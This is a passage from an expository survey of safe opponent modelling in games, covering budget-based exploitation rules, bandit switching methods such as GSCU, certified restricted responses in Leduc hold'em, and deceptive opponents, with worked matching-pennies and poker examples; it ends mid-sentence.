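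The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It bounds how far the trained strategy's worst-case return can fall below the best possible, and the bound depends on how closely the stand-in matches the recorded behaviour. If future rewards are discounted by 1% a step and the mismatch is 0.01 (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions), the bound is 28 times the largest possible return. It falls to 4% of that return only when the mismatch is about 0.0001.

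The recordings may also be deliberately misleading. A deceiver that knows a future opponent will study its matches can make mistakes in unimportant games and avoid them in important ones. Conservative adaptation prepares for unexpected play only in situations that the recordings do not cover, so an agent using it would expect the deceiver to repeat those mistakes.

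## Limiting the total loss over a repeated match

If a limit applies only to one hand at a time, the possible total loss grows with the number of hands. A restricted response that can lose 0.1 small bets a hand could lose 300 small bets over 3,000 hands. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a limit of this kind. It starts from a strategy with a known worst case and allows every later strategy to fall below that worst case by up to a fixed amount, ρ, per hand, so the possible additional loss is ρ times the number of hands.

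A modeller can instead limit its total loss over the match. It is safe over T rounds if its expected total payoff is at least T times the game value, whatever the opponent does. It can use very exploitable strategies in some rounds, as long as its earlier gains cover the possible loss.

### Early versions

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, limited how exploitable the modeller's strategy can be in each round. Among the strategies within that limit, the modeller chooses the best one according to its model. After the round, the limit changes by the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move minus the game value. It also rises by a small allowance, β/t in round t, where β is the most the modeller can lose below the game value in one round.

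The modeller's expected total loss is at most the sum of the allowances. In matching pennies, this maximum is about 5.2 over 100 rounds and 9.8 over 10,000. It keeps growing as the match gets longer, but its average per round shrinks towards zero.

McCracken and Bowling added this rule to each of 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, one at a time, and replayed the tournament. Fifteen of the programs scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. Five had negative totals without the rule, and all five had positive totals with it.

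The following year, Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* required a learner to do well against a chosen class of opponents and against copies of itself, and to average within ε of its maximin value against any opponent. One of their algorithms switches to its maximin strategy whenever its average payoff falls too low. Limiting the average loss is a looser standard than limiting the total loss. If ε is 0.01, a learner that gets 0.01 less than its maximin value in each of 10,000 rounds meets the standard, though it has lost 100 in total.

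### Gifts

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), which expands on a 2012 conference paper, removes the allowance. The modeller starts with nothing to risk and depends on gifts from its opponent. An opponent gives a gift when its strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the modeller's, which means the modeller could have played that equilibrium strategy and earned more than the game value.

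An opponent cannot give gifts in matching pennies, because every strategy breaks even against a fair coin toss, which is the modeller's only equilibrium strategy. The same holds in rock-paper-scissors, where any mixture of moves breaks even against a player who chooses all three equally often. In both games, the opponent loses by its mistakes only if the modeller leaves equilibrium to exploit them.

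Adding a bad action to a game makes gifts possible. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies can also forfeit a round, which gives the modeller 0.5 whatever the modeller plays. The game value is still 0, because a sensible opponent never forfeits. But an opponent that does forfeit makes a gift of 0.5, since its expected loss from tossing a coin would have been 0.

Some serious mistakes in poker are not gifts. In Kuhn poker, a second player who bluffs with every jack is far from equilibrium, but betting the jack earns as much as checking it when the first player plays an equilibrium strategy. Calling a bet with the jack is a gift, because the jack cannot win.

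### Risking only what has been won in expectation

Ganzfried and Sandholm's best-known rule is called Risk What You've Won in Expectation. The modeller keeps a budget that starts at zero. In each round, it plays the strategy that does best against its model among those whose exploitability is no higher than the budget. It then updates the budget:

new budget = old budget + expected payoff against the opponent's action − game value

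In a five-round example of matching pennies with forfeits, the modeller has a model from earlier matches that predicts mostly heads. With a budget of k, the modeller can show heads with probability (1 + k)/2 if k is below 1, and every time if k is 1 or more.

| Round | Budget | Chance that the modeller shows heads | Opponent's action | Expected payoff | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Forfeit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
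| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | Heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | Tails | −1 | 0 |

In round 6, the modeller goes back to tossing a fair coin. It lost 2 in the last two rounds, but it had already won 2 in expectation, so its expected total is 0, the game value.

Safety follows from the way the budget is updated. The modeller never plays a strategy that could lose more than the budget in expectation, so the budget never becomes negative. The final budget equals the modeller's expected total payoff minus T times the game value, so this total is at least T times the game value.

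A poker program sees only one line of play in each hand, so it doesn't know what the opponent would have done with other cards or after other bets. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a version for games where the players reveal their cards after every hand. The program assumes that the opponent would have made the best possible choice at every decision except the ones it saw.

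This is very cautious. At one of the equilibria of Kuhn poker, the first player bets with every king and never with a queen. A second player who always calls with the jack then loses an extra chip whenever the cards are king against jack. That is one deal in six, so the true gift averages 1/6 of a chip a hand. The program adds 1/6 to its budget only after hands in which it sees the call, so the budget grows by an average of 1/36 a hand.

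### Why actual winnings are not safe to risk

In round 2 of the example, the modeller might have randomly picked tails and lost 1. The budget would still have risen by 0.5, because the modeller's strategy was good against heads and the loss was bad luck.

A deceiver can profit from the modeller's good luck, even in matching pennies. Suppose the modeller risks whatever it has actually won. It tosses a coin in round 1 and wins half the time. After a win, it shows heads in round 2, and a deceiver who expects this shows tails and wins. After a loss, the modeller has nothing to risk, so it tosses a coin again and breaks even on average in round 2. Round 1 also breaks even on average, so the modeller's expected total over the two rounds is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5.

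If they continue in this way, the deceiver can expect to win about 7 over 100 rounds and 79 over 10,000. It doesn't have to lose anything on purpose as bait, because chance regularly puts the modeller ahead, and the modeller then loses its winnings back to the deceiver. A budget based on expected winnings would have stayed at zero throughout.

### Tests against opponents that change strategy

Jeary and Turrini slightly adapted three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's rules and tested them against the same four kinds of opponent as the original study. The "save for the end" rule plays equilibrium until its budget can cover exploiting the opponent for the rest of the match. The "wait until affordable" rule plays equilibrium unless its budget covers the full exploitability of a best response. The third rule, the one in the example, uses whatever budget it has.

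The programs played as first player in a six-card version of Kuhn poker. The table shows their average payoffs, in chips per hand, over 1,000-hand matches for programs that start from a nearly exact equilibrium strategy. The game value is negative (−0.0611) because the first player is at a disadvantage.

| Opponent | Equilibrium play | Save for the end | Wait until affordable | Risk expected winnings |
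|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.1407 | 0.1717 | 0.2017 | 0.2701 |
| Close to equilibrium | −0.0376 | −0.0370 | −0.0366 | −0.0360 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.0412 | −0.0420 | −0.0397 | −0.0352 |
| Equilibrium | −0.0611 | −0.0611 | −0.0611 | −0.0609 |

The opponent in the third row changes its play as a deceiver would, although it plays its first 100 hands at random rather than trying to plant a particular false model. Against it, the rule that risks expected winnings finished about 6 chips ahead of equilibrium play over the match. Once the opponent switched to a best response, it won back some but not all of the program's earlier profit. One likely reason is that the opponent can win back only what the program has added to its budget, and the program's cautious bookkeeping leaves much of its winnings out of that budget.

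The rule that saves for the end did slightly worse than equilibrium play here. It starts exploiting its opponent late in the match, when this opponent has stopped making mistakes. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm's original version had the same weakness.

### Starting from an imperfect strategy

These rules need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value in the formula with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the modeller starts with. The modeller is then guaranteed to do no worse over the match than that worst case. Ge and colleagues also use the starting strategy as the benchmark, but apply that benchmark to each adjusted strategy separately.

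With this change, the modeller can build up a budget even in ordinary matching pennies, because any opponent that fails to exploit the flaws in its starting strategy is in effect giving it gifts. Suppose that strategy shows heads 55% of the time, so its worst-case expected payoff is −0.1 a round. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, its expected payoff is 0, so the budget grows by an average of 0.1 a round.

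To produce imperfect starting strategies, Jeary and Turrini computed equilibria for smaller decks and stretched them to fit six cards. The table compares fixed play with the rule that risks expected winnings:

| Starting strategy computed for | Worst case | Fixed, against random play | With the rule | Fixed, against the changing opponent | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cards | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
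| 5 cards | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.371 | −0.060 | −0.035 |
| 4 cards | −0.075 | 0.079 | 0.400 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| 3 cards | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

Against random play, the program with the worst starting strategy won the most, because its low benchmark let its budget grow fastest. That does not justify starting with a bad strategy, because a deceiver who understood the three-card program could hold it to −0.098 a hand, 37 chips worse over 1,000 hands than the six-card program's guarantee.

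### Accepting a small fixed loss

A modeller with an exact equilibrium strategy and no gifts still earns nothing from the player who shows heads 70% of the time. A starting budget of 1 would help, but the modeller could lose it in one unlucky round. If the modeller always shows heads while it has budget left, it has a 3/7 chance of eventually running out, after which it tosses a coin for the rest of the match.

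Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, solve this by starting with much smaller risks. Their method combines the equilibrium strategy with a no-regret learner whose total regret is at most R:

1. The modeller follows the learner with probability α and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. At first, α is 1/R.
2. It estimates how much more the best single action would have earned than the equilibrium strategy since the current phase began.
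3. When this estimate passes 2R, it doubles α, restarts the learner and begins a new phase.
4. Once α reaches 1, it follows the learner for the rest of the match.

During a phase, the learner can fall behind the equilibrium strategy by at most R. The modeller follows the learner only a fraction α of the time, so it falls behind by at most αR, which is 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. A phase ends only when the best action is 2R ahead of equilibrium play. The learner is within R of the best action, so by then it is at least R ahead of equilibrium play, and the modeller has gained at least αR. If the fourth phase goes as badly as possible, the modeller loses 8 after gaining at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, for a net loss of at most 1.

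This bound applies when payoffs span a range of 1. In matching pennies, where they run from −1 to 1, the modeller's expected loss is at most 2, however long the match lasts. The modeller needs no gifts because it starts by risking a tiny loss before it has won anything, then takes larger risks only when its winnings from exploiting the opponent can cover them.

Unlike Ganzfried and Sandholm, Müller and colleagues also prove how much the modeller gains. Its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, if the opponent's strategies don't depend on what the modeller does and some fixed strategy would win a steady amount from them. The modeller's regret compared with the best fixed strategy grows roughly as √T/δ, where δ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium strategy gives to any action.

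The modeller must know the length of the match in advance, and its equilibrium strategy must use every action. Similar methods already existed for players who can see what each action would have earned, but Müller and colleagues assume that the modeller sees only its own payoff, as in poker, so it learns about an action only by trying it. If the equilibrium strategy always chose the same action, the modeller would have to take extra risks to learn about the others, and earlier work had proved that a constant loss is then impossible. If the equilibrium strategy leaves out some actions, the modeller can apply the method to the rest, but it then misses any profit that depends on the omitted actions.

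The gains can come slowly. With the settings from the proof, R is about 235 in a 10,000-round match of matching pennies, so the modeller starts by following the learner 0.4% of the time. Against the 70% heads player, each phase takes roughly 2,350 rounds. By the end of the match, the modeller follows the learner only about 7% of the time and has earned less than 2% of the 4,000 that a best response would earn. In a match of a million rounds, it would follow the learner completely after about 280,000 rounds.

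The method worked much faster when Müller and colleagues tested it in Kuhn poker over 1,000 rounds, presumably with less cautious settings. One opponent played equilibrium except that it always bet with the jack. Over-bluffing is not a gift (a mistake that loses money against equilibrium play), so equilibrium play won nothing from it. The new method at first earned about as much as equilibrium play, then began to exploit the opponent almost as well as possible. An ordinary no-regret learner eventually won at the same rate, but it lost money while it was learning.

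### Gifts as bait

A deceiver could give gifts on purpose to build up the modeller's budget. The four failed bluffs that baited a poker program in an earlier section would not add to it, because they break even on average against an equilibrium player and so are not gifts. A modeller that risks only its expected winnings starts at equilibrium, so its budget is still zero after those bluffs and it doesn't start calling too often.

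Raising the stakes doesn't help the deceiver either, as long as the modeller measures its budget in chips. If the deceiver gives away 8 chips in small pots, it can expect to win back at most those 8 in large ones, plus anything else the modeller has won in expectation.

A deceiver can win back the genuine gifts it gives. Suppose it forfeits 20 rounds of matching pennies, which gives the modeller 10. If the modeller models it with a simple tally, the deceiver can predict the modeller's choices and win 1 a round until the budget is gone. The deceiver only breaks even, but the modeller loses all the gifts, which an equilibrium player would have kept. An opponent who forfeited by mistake could recover in the same way.

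Safety in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense therefore guarantees the modeller the game value, but the modeller can still lose the gifts. It could protect part of them by adding only half of each gift to its budget, but it would then exploit weak opponents more slowly.

Müller and colleagues' method does protect the gifts, because it guarantees the modeller's result relative to what equilibrium play would have earned against the same opponent actions. Equilibrium play would have kept all 10, so the modeller can expect to keep at least 8. The deceiver can win back at most what the modeller gained by leaving equilibrium, plus 2.

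| | Equilibrium play | Risk expected winnings | Constant-loss method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after 20 forfeits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest expected total if the opponent is a deceiver | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected total if the opponent then shows heads 70% of the time for 10,000 rounds | 10 | About 4,000 | Under 100 |

The last row shows the advantage of putting the gifts at risk. With a budget of 10, the modeller can show heads every time from the start, with about a 1 in 5,000 chance of using up the budget before its winnings build up. The constant-loss method is still in its early phases when the match ends.

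Neither method guarantees a profit from an opponent who adapts. A deceiver can play mostly heads while the modeller is cautious and switch to equilibrium play as soon as the modeller starts to exploit the pattern. The modeller then gains and loses almost nothing. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a modeller with a constant-loss guarantee can win from adaptive opponents in zero-sum games.

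## Acting greedily when confident and conservatively when in doubt

A modeller can keep two strategies, one that exploits the opponent and one that is safe, and switch between them during the match instead of hedging within one strategy. In *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) built such a program, GSCU, for opponents whose strategies are unknown and may change.

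### How GSCU works

The first two steps take place before the match and the other two during it:

1. A neural network learns to compress the strategy of each training opponent into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A second network learns to predict an opponent's actions from its embedding and the current situation.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a single response policy that takes an embedding as one of its inputs, so the same policy plays differently against different opponents.
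3. The program keeps a probability distribution over embeddings and updates it by Bayes' rule after every episode, such as a hand of poker. The greedy policy is the response policy, given the current estimate.
4. A bandit algorithm chooses between the greedy policy and a fixed conservative one.

In Kuhn poker, an embedding of a second player who avoids obvious blunders would need only two numbers, how often the player bets with a jack after a check and how often the player calls a bet with a queen. Suppose the program has seen the opponent bet with eight of ten jacks after a check. If it started with every betting rate equally likely, it now estimates the rate at 75%, compared with one third at equilibrium. At that rate, when the program checks with a queen and the opponent bets, the bet is a bluff three times in seven, so calling gains an average of 0.71 chips over folding.

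An embedding can also describe an opponent that falls between the ones in training. A program that weighs a fixed list of types has to settle on one of them, like the rock-paper-scissors program in an earlier section that became certain of the least inaccurate of three wrong candidates. But the embedding only covers opponents that resemble those in the training set, and a player who deliberately switches strategy may not resemble any of them.

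A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. GSCU uses an adversarial bandit algorithm, whose guarantee holds even if an opponent controls the payoffs. The most popular algorithm of this type is Exp3, which *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015) describes in detail. Exp3 weights each option exponentially by its estimated total payoff and adds a small chance of picking at random. To make up for the rounds when it did not pick an option, it divides each payoff by the probability of having chosen that option. For example, if it had a 20% chance of choosing the greedy policy and earned 1 with it, it adds 5 to that policy's estimated total.

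### The regret argument

Fu and colleagues argue that choosing between the policies in this way gives lower regret than sticking to either. The reasoning can be laid out like this:

1. A program that is always greedy can lose an amount proportional to the number of episodes, T, if its model is wrong. A program that is always conservative can miss an amount proportional to T if the model is right.
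2. The bandit's expected total falls short of the better policy's by an amount that grows only with √T.
3. If the conservative policy is an equilibrium strategy, it earns at least the game value whatever the opponent does. The program's average payoff can therefore fall below the game value only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the match goes on.

This limit also holds against a deceiver, but it is loose. With two policies and payoffs that span a range of 1, the original guarantee for Exp3 allows an expected shortfall of about 3.1√T over T rounds. Payoffs in Kuhn poker run from −2 to 2, so the expected shortfall could be as much as 0.12 chips a hand over 10,000 hands. The limit falls below 0.01 chips a hand only after about 1.5 million hands.

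*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) follows the same plan with a variant of Exp3, and also proves a lower bound on the greedy policy's expected reward. The constant-loss method of Müller and colleagues avoids the √T shortfall against the safe policy, but it uses a simple learner in place of the trained greedy policy, so it would have to learn how to exploit each opponent from scratch.

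### Results in Kuhn poker and predator-prey

Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and in a predator-prey game, where agents chase others across a plane. The opponents included some seen in training, new ones, a mixture of both, and some that adapted during the match. They report that GSCU did better than the best earlier methods. An adaptive opponent is a harder test than a fixed one, but it isn't necessarily deceptive, since it can adjust to its recent results without ever losing on purpose.

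GSCU did much worse when Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, used it as a comparison for their own program, PACE. In Kuhn poker, each program played first against ten new opponents for 100 hands each. These are the average payoffs:

| Program | Chips per hand | Gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | −0.056 | 0 |
| GSCU | −0.041 | 0.015 |
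| PACE | 0.047 | 0.103 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.077 | 0.133 |

The first row follows from the rules of the game, because the ten opponents differed only in how often they bluffed with a jack and called with a queen, and neither choice affects what an equilibrium player earns. GSCU collected about a ninth of the available profit, but its results varied by 0.021 between training runs, so that gain could be luck.

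The short match was part of the problem, because GSCU at first uses its conservative policy much of the time. Ma and colleagues found that it was still improving when the 100 hands ended. GSCU also assumes that the program learns the opponent's observations and actions after each episode, an advantage that PACE did not need.

The conservative policy can also deprive the model of evidence. Ma and colleagues show this with a cooperative cooking game in which the partner handles only the ingredients it likes. GSCU's conservative policy rarely prepared a dish that the partner wanted, so the partner mostly stood still and revealed nothing. GSCU succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 55% for PACE, which had received a bonus during training for actions that helped identify the other player. In Kuhn poker, PACE learned to play more aggressively for the first ten hands, which led to more showdowns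 and so revealed more cards.

In a predator-prey game, the program and a partner each had to follow a different prey, and each could see only a small area around itself. GSCU scored −4.72, almost the same as a program with no opponent model (−4.73). PACE scored −3.93, and the best possible responses scored −2.82. GSCU updates its greedy policy once per episode, and each match had only five episodes.

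Caen and colleagues dealt with the shortage of evidence while training StratFormer. In the first phase, the program played an equilibrium strategy but chose a random action 15% of the time, so that it would see how opponents respond to unusual play. It began learning to exploit them once its prediction error had stayed low for three checks in a row, or after 3,000 training rounds at the latest. It makes this switch only once, before it meets a real opponent.

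### Can a deceiver buy greedy play?

The get-taught-and-exploited problem leads to an objection to any modeller that becomes greedy when it is confident:

1. The modeller acts greedily once it is confident in its opponent model.
2. Its confidence depends on how the opponent has behaved.
3. The opponent chooses how to behave and knows roughly what makes the modeller confident.
4. Behaving that way costs the opponent less than it can win from greedy play before the modeller becomes conservative again.
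5. Therefore, a deceiver can buy greedy play for the price of the bait and make a profit.

A modeller becomes confident when the opponent's past actions fit one strategy well, but the opponent may not keep using that strategy, and a deceiver can be more consistent than an honest player. If the modeller compares a player who always shows heads with a fair coin-flipper, ten heads in a row favour the first by 1,024 to 1. A player who honestly shows heads 70% of the time would need about 84 rounds, on average, to produce equally strong evidence of that habit.

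The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because it depends on the price of the bait. Some baits are free while the modeller is conservative, such as bluffing with every jack as the second player in Kuhn poker. The best response to a player who does this is to check every hand and call every bet except when holding the jack. These are the first player's expected payoffs in chips per hand, if the second player otherwise plays well:

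| Second player | First player at equilibrium | First player using the greedy response |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with one jack in three | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Bluffs with every jack | −0.056 | 0.167 |
| Never bluffs | −0.056 | −0.167 |

While the modeller is greedy, the deceiver loses 0.22 chips on each hand it bluffs as bait and gains 0.11 on each hand after it stops bluffing. If it can tell when the modeller becomes greedy and stops bluffing at once, it loses nothing on the bait. If it notices late, it breaks even only once the modeller has played twice as many greedy hands after the bluffing stops as before.

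Despite its name, GSCU doesn't satisfy the first premise. Its bandit chooses the greedy policy because that policy has earned more, regardless of the model's uncertainty. A deceiver therefore has to lose to the greedy policy to make GSCU choose it more often.

### What judging by payoffs achieves

A simple version of the rule shows how much greedy play then loses. Suppose a modeller in matching pennies can see what both policies would have earned, and acts greedily with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1G)), where G is the greedy policy's total minus the conservative policy's. The conservative policy tosses a fair coin. The greedy policy shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often so far, or heads if the counts are equal. A deceiver shows heads 20 times and then tails 20 times.

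In the first half, the chance of greedy play rises from 50% to 88%, and the deceiver can expect to lose 14.1. In the second half, it wins back 14.5, for a profit of 0.4 over 40 rounds. A longer bait would never raise the profit from one such cycle above 0.5. If the deceiver skips the bait and counters the greedy policy in every round, it wins about 7 in total by the time the modeller has almost stopped playing greedily. A learner that always followed its tally would have lost every round.

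Judging policies by their payoffs therefore makes the fourth premise nearly false for long baits, since the deceiver loses almost as much during the bait as it gains from the greedy play that follows. Exploitation still isn't profitable for the modeller, however, because after one of these cycles it is slightly worse off than if it had tossed a coin throughout.

Payoffs are also a noisy guide, especially in poker, and dividing them by small probabilities makes Exp3's estimates even noisier. PACE instead discards its record and starts exploring again when rewards suggest that the other player has changed. When Ma and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through ten episodes of the cooking game, PACE still succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% when the partner stayed the same. After each reset, a deceiver would have to give up reward to bait PACE again, but PACE would have no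 memory of the previous bait.

Regret also takes the opponent's behaviour as given, which is a problem here as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an opponent forfeits every round of matching pennies, giving the modeller 0.5 each time, until the modeller first acts greedily. The opponent then tosses a fair coin for the rest of the match. After that, greedy and conservative play both earn 0 on average, so the modeller has almost no regret, even though it would have earned 0.5 a round by staying conservative.

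Policy regret measures this kind of loss by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by using one policy throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted to that policy. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), Arora and colleagues had earlier proved that some adaptive opponents can make any learning algorithm's policy regret grow in proportion to the length of the match, even if its ordinary regret doesn't. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can avoid this by keeping each policy for more rounds than the opponent remembers. That would not help against the opponent in the example, which never forgets.

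### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Boning Li and Longbo Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* presents CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), a method that uses confidence in the opponent model only to decide what to try. A separate calculation then determines whether the resulting strategy is safe enough to play.

The program begins with an equilibrium strategy. In a match of 800 hands, it reconsiders its play after 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 hands:

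1. It groups similar decisions into pools and counts how often the opponent has taken each action in each pool. In Leduc hold'em, there are 12 pools, based on the strength of the opponent's hand and whether the opponent is facing a raise. When the cards stay hidden, the program divides each observation among the hands the opponent could have held.
2. For each action, it calculates a range that probably contains the true frequency.
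3. It treats a deviation as confirmed only if the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
4. It builds an opponent model that equals the equilibrium strategy except for the confirmed deviations. For each of these, it assumes the smallest deviation within the range.
5. It computes a restricted response to this model, with p setting how far to trust it.
6. It calculates the certificate, which is the exploitability of the exact strategy it is about to play. If the certificate is above a chosen budget, it discards the strategy and tries a lower p.

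The ranges come from confidence sequences, which are wider than ordinary 95% intervals so that the program can check them any number of times. Checking an ordinary interval after every hand would eventually produce a false alarm. If an opponent plays equilibrium throughout, the chance that the program ever wrongly confirms a deviation in any of its 30 frequencies is at most 5%, under Li and Huang's assumptions about how the program samples the hands.

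For example, suppose the equilibrium strategy raises 20% of the time in some pool, and the opponent has raised in 60 of 100 chances. With the settings from Li and Huang's main test, the range runs from about 37% to 83%. Its lower end is above 30%, so the program confirms that the opponent raises too often. The model adds 17 percentage points to the raising frequency at every decision in the pool, although the observed difference is 40. After 600 raises in 1,000 chances, it would add nearly 33 percentage points.

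Adding the same amount to every frequency keeps the model's deviation from equilibrium in the right direction. If the program instead set every frequency in the pool to 37%, the modelled opponent would raise less often than equilibrium at any decision where the equilibrium strategy raises half the time.

At each checkpoint, the program first recomputes the response for the current p, because the model has changed. It lowers p until the certificate is within the budget, then tries up to two higher values from the list 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Getting from equilibrium to p = 0.7 therefore takes at least three checkpoints. If no deviation remains confirmed, the program goes back to equilibrium at once.

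### The bound on each hand

Let B be the certificate of the strategy in use and v the modeller's game value. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's game value is −v.

1. The certificate is the most any opponent can win above its own game value, so no opponent can expect to win more than −v + B.
2. The modeller's expected payoff is the negative of the opponent's, so it is at least v − B.
3. The program plays only strategies whose certificate is within the budget, so its expected payoff is at least v minus the budget in every hand.

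The proof doesn't depend on the opponent model, so a false model can reduce the modeller's profit but cannot break the limit. The limit holds even if the opponent knows the modeller's strategy and responds perfectly. The program must play exactly the strategy it checked, because mixing in anything else afterwards would invalidate the certificate. If the game value is approximate, its possible error must be added to the limit.

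This answers the objection that a deceiver can make the modeller falsely confident, but differently from GSCU. A deceiver can still induce greedy play, but the modeller sets a limit in advance on how much greedy play can lose per hand.

The limit applies to each hand, so losses can still add up. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the expected total loss could reach 120 chips over 800 hands. The program also never forgets old observations, so a long bait could keep the false model in place for a long time. If the opponent in the example raised in 600 of 1,000 chances and then never raised again, the deviation would remain confirmed for about 680 more chances.

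### Tests in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang compared several methods against 24 fixed opponents. Twelve played equilibrium except for one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly from it at every decision. The table shows the average gain in the last fifth of each 800-hand match.

| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
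|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR, budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy (oracle) | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

The yes-or-no gate uses actual winnings to decide whether to switch from equilibrium play to a best response to its opponent model. It tries the best response in 10% of hands and switches to it completely once those trials have clearly made money. Because of luck, the profit usually takes too long to become clear. The gate never switched against any of the 12 opponents with small deviations. It lost money to three of the 24 opponents, by up to 0.068 chips a hand, because it kept running costly trials that stayed inconclusive.

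CS-RNR gained about six times as much as the gate, but only 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have won. Most of its advantage over the gate comes from the cautious model and the restricted response, since a version that used both with p fixed at 0.5 gained nearly as much. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, CS-RNR with a budget of 0.30 gained 0.234 with an exploitability of 0.254. Fixing p at 0.7 gained 0.235 with an exploitability of 0.248, so adjusting p during the match did not improve the trade-off. CS-RNR does check how exploitable its strategies are before playing them, whereas someone who fixes p finds out only afterwards.

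Three tests used opponents that changed on purpose. In the most relevant, decoy-then-punish, the opponent shows a strong bias until the modeller starts to exploit it, then plays a best response to the modeller's strategy. Against this opponent, CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 over the match. The same program without a budget lost 1.25 a hand, or about 1,000 in total.

In another test, the opponent computed a new best response every time the program changed its strategy. CS-RNR's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063, exactly the certificate's limit, while the version without a budget lost an average of 1.79 a hand. In the third test, the opponent played equilibrium for 400 hands and then developed a bias, which the program was slow to detect. In all three tests, no hand's expected loss exceeded its certificate by more than a small allowance for numerical error.

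The highest certificate in these tests was 0.069, less than half the budget. A deceiver who chose the bait to maximise p might have won more than 0.009 a hand, but the proof limits any deceiver to 0.15.

### Slow confirmation and small games

Confirming a deviation takes a lot of evidence. In 800 hands of Leduc, each pool gets between 40 and 155 observations. With the settings of the main test, these are the smallest differences from equilibrium that the program could confirm:

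| Observations in the pool | Range around the observed frequency | Smallest difference it could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±35 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| 155 | ±18 | 28 |
| 1,000 | ±7 | 17 |

An opponent who raises 28% of the time where equilibrium raises 10% could play for hundreds of hands without CS-RNR reacting. In the main test, CS-RNR left equilibrium against only two of the 12 opponents with small deviations. With a detector better suited to long matches, it left equilibrium against one of them in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. It lost about 0.002 chips a hand against two of those seven. The loss was within the budget, but it shows that exploiting a confirmed deviation isn't always profitable.

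A larger version of Leduc with five card ranks was harder. Of 12 opponents with small deviations, the program confirmed none in 800 hands, one in 2,400 and four in 5,000. Even in the longest matches, it gained an average of only 0.007 of the 0.38 chips available per hand.

Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they come up rarely. For the larger game, Li and Huang built three opponents that misplayed a pair when facing a bet. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each. CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands because it hardly ever saw the situation.

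Players in Liar's Dice bluff about hidden dice, but both show them at the end of every game, so the program doesn't have to guess what the opponent held. It captured between 67% and 100% of the possible gain from the opponents whose deviations it confirmed.

The method also needs a game small enough to solve. Leduc has 288 distinct decision situations and the five-rank version has 780. Calculating a certificate takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc and 12 in the five-rank version, but computing each restricted response takes about 7 and 35 seconds, respectively. An exact certificate requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is impractical in a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Li and Huang leave approximate certificates for such games to future work. An approximation would keep the guarantee only if it never underestimated exploitability.

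### When the opponent learns from every use

Confirming that a response works is slow even when the opponent's strategy is fixed. If the opponent learns each time the modeller tries a response, past success may not show that the response will work again. Lyu and Xu (2026) study this problem in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*.

In their example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. The player can then take two, leaving four, or one, leaving five. Either way, the opponent can win by leaving three, so the player wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. Each time the opponent reaches a position, it becomes less likely to make a mistake there, so a strategy that has won most of its practice games may no longer work.

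Lyu and Xu let a player try strategies in practice games, then select one for the next game or select none. A selected strategy should have at least a target chance of winning that game, such as 60%. The player wants the probability of selecting a strategy whose chance of winning has fallen below the target to be at most ε.

If the player uses only the record of play to decide when to stop, no rule can both meet this requirement and reliably select a good strategy when there is one. The opponent sees the same record, so it can predict when the player will stop, then fix its own weakness just before the next game. More evidence doesn't help, because the opponent changes after the last observation.

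The player therefore needs a private source of randomness. Lyu and Xu's rule, called SPAR, works like this for a single strategy:

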